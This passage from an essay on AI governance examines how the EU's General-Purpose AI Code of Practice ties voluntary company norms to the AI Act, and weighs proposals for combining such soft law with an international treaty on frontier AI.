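The claim that soft law complements binding law is easiest to defend where a law states a duty and a voluntary code explains how to meet it. Companies might need the code to know what the law requires, and they could ignore it if there were no law.

*Blurred Lines* (Green, 2020) found that private rules on carbon offsets largely complemented government rules, but most of the links were weak because companies used the private standards voluntarily and not to comply with the law. Campaign groups did the most to connect private and government rules, and governments were most likely to use private rules where many of these groups were active.

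The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a stronger link to the law. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society. Independent experts wrote the code, which the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

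The safety chapter makes much of what companies promised at Seoul a way to comply with the law. Signatories write a safety and security framework, always assess the risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the Act, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It takes commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

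The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", and that no Chinese companies had signed. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to Bertuzzi, the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

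Meta and the Chinese developers have not signed the code, but they must still comply with the Act when they offer models in the EU, and must show in some other way that they do. A company that refuses a pledge like the White House Accord has no such underlying duty. The power to fine is only a few months old, so it is too early to say how much it will change what developers do.

The code mainly governs relations between developers and the Commission. It gives people harmed by a model no way to seek redress, so the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines remain useful even in Europe.

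### What company norms could add to an AI treaty

A treaty on frontier AI would have to do more than the EU code, because the governments that joined it would not all share a legislature or a regulator. Company norms could help in four ways.

The simplest reason to use soft law alongside a treaty is speed. Experts drafted the EU code in about ten months, while governments have been negotiating the business and human rights treaty for 12 years. A norm could set expectations during treaty negotiations, and companies' experience with it would show negotiators which requirements worked. But a government that didn't want to negotiate could use the norm as a reason not to.

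Company norms also apply to developers in countries that stay out of a treaty. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous training, a developer could move its computing to a country that had not joined. The UNGPs would still apply to it there, and customers and investors in other countries could press it to follow them. Such pressure has usually been weak, so it would be a poor substitute for getting that country to join.

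Treaty negotiators also need shared definitions, and they could borrow some from the norms for companies. Due diligence means much the same in the UNGPs, the OECD Guidelines and the laws based on them, and the Seoul commitments share some wording with their Chinese counterpart. But negotiators would have to decide how much risk is too much, or how much computing power should trigger controls, because these norms contain no such figures.

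Treaties usually let only governments complain about breaches, and a government may not want to quarrel with a powerful neighbour over a few injured citizens. An AI treaty could instead require each member to run an office, like the National Contact Points (NCPs) under the OECD Guidelines, that takes complaints from individuals and can demand documents. A Kenyan data labeller could then complain in Beijing about a Chinese developer, which the OECD Guidelines do not make possible.

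### What only governments can supply

Norms for companies cannot compel them to give outsiders access. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants because member governments have passed laws that let them in. METR and other evaluators, by contrast, see unreleased models only when developers allow it.

Norms also cannot guarantee that rivals will be equally careful, which leaves a cautious company at a disadvantage. A treaty can make each country's restraint conditional on the others', and inspections can give each some confidence that the others are complying. Governments can also authorise developers to slow down together, which might otherwise break competition law.

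State programmes are the largest gap, because armies and intelligence agencies can train their own models and norms for companies do not bind them. A company can refuse to help, as Anthropic refused some uses by the US Defense Department, but the government may find a more willing supplier or do the work itself.

Treaties do not automatically fill this gap. The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in 2024 as the first binding treaty on AI, does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. The negotiators left governments the most discretion on these two points, where an agreement on frontier AI would matter most.

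### Proposals for combining the two

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University counted 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and found that fewer than a third publicly mentioned any means of enforcing or implementing them. To make soft law stronger, they suggested building in such mechanisms from the start. This would be an improvement, but most of the mechanisms would still depend on the organisations that adopted the programmes.

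Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed a version of the preparation claim in 2024. Legislators would first require frontier developers to follow broad safety principles, under close supervision. Regulators would then write more specific rules as they learned what worked. This approach has an advantage over the way due diligence became law, because the principles would bind companies from the start. But it requires regulators who understand the models well enough to challenge a developer's interpretation of the principles, and few governments have many such regulators.

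Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that private bodies make up for this shortage. Governments would set the results they wanted and license private regulators, and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Unlike orchestration, which relies on persuasion, this scheme would be compulsory for developers. But they could still choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme would depend heavily on governments being willing to withdraw licences.

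Other proposals start with a treaty. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggested a framework convention, in which governments would agree on broad aims first and add detailed protocols later. The protocols could draw on norms for companies. A smaller group of countries could also negotiate a protocol on an urgent risk without waiting for the rest.

Robert Trager and colleagues dealt most directly with the problem of rivals when they proposed, in 2023, an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Countries would have to make their developers meet agreed safety standards to earn a certificate, and members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. Developers everywhere would then have a commercial reason to want their governments to apply the standards, which could draw on the EU code or the Seoul commitments.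 But the scheme would need the United States and China to join early, because few countries could stop importing everything made with the help of American or Chinese AI.
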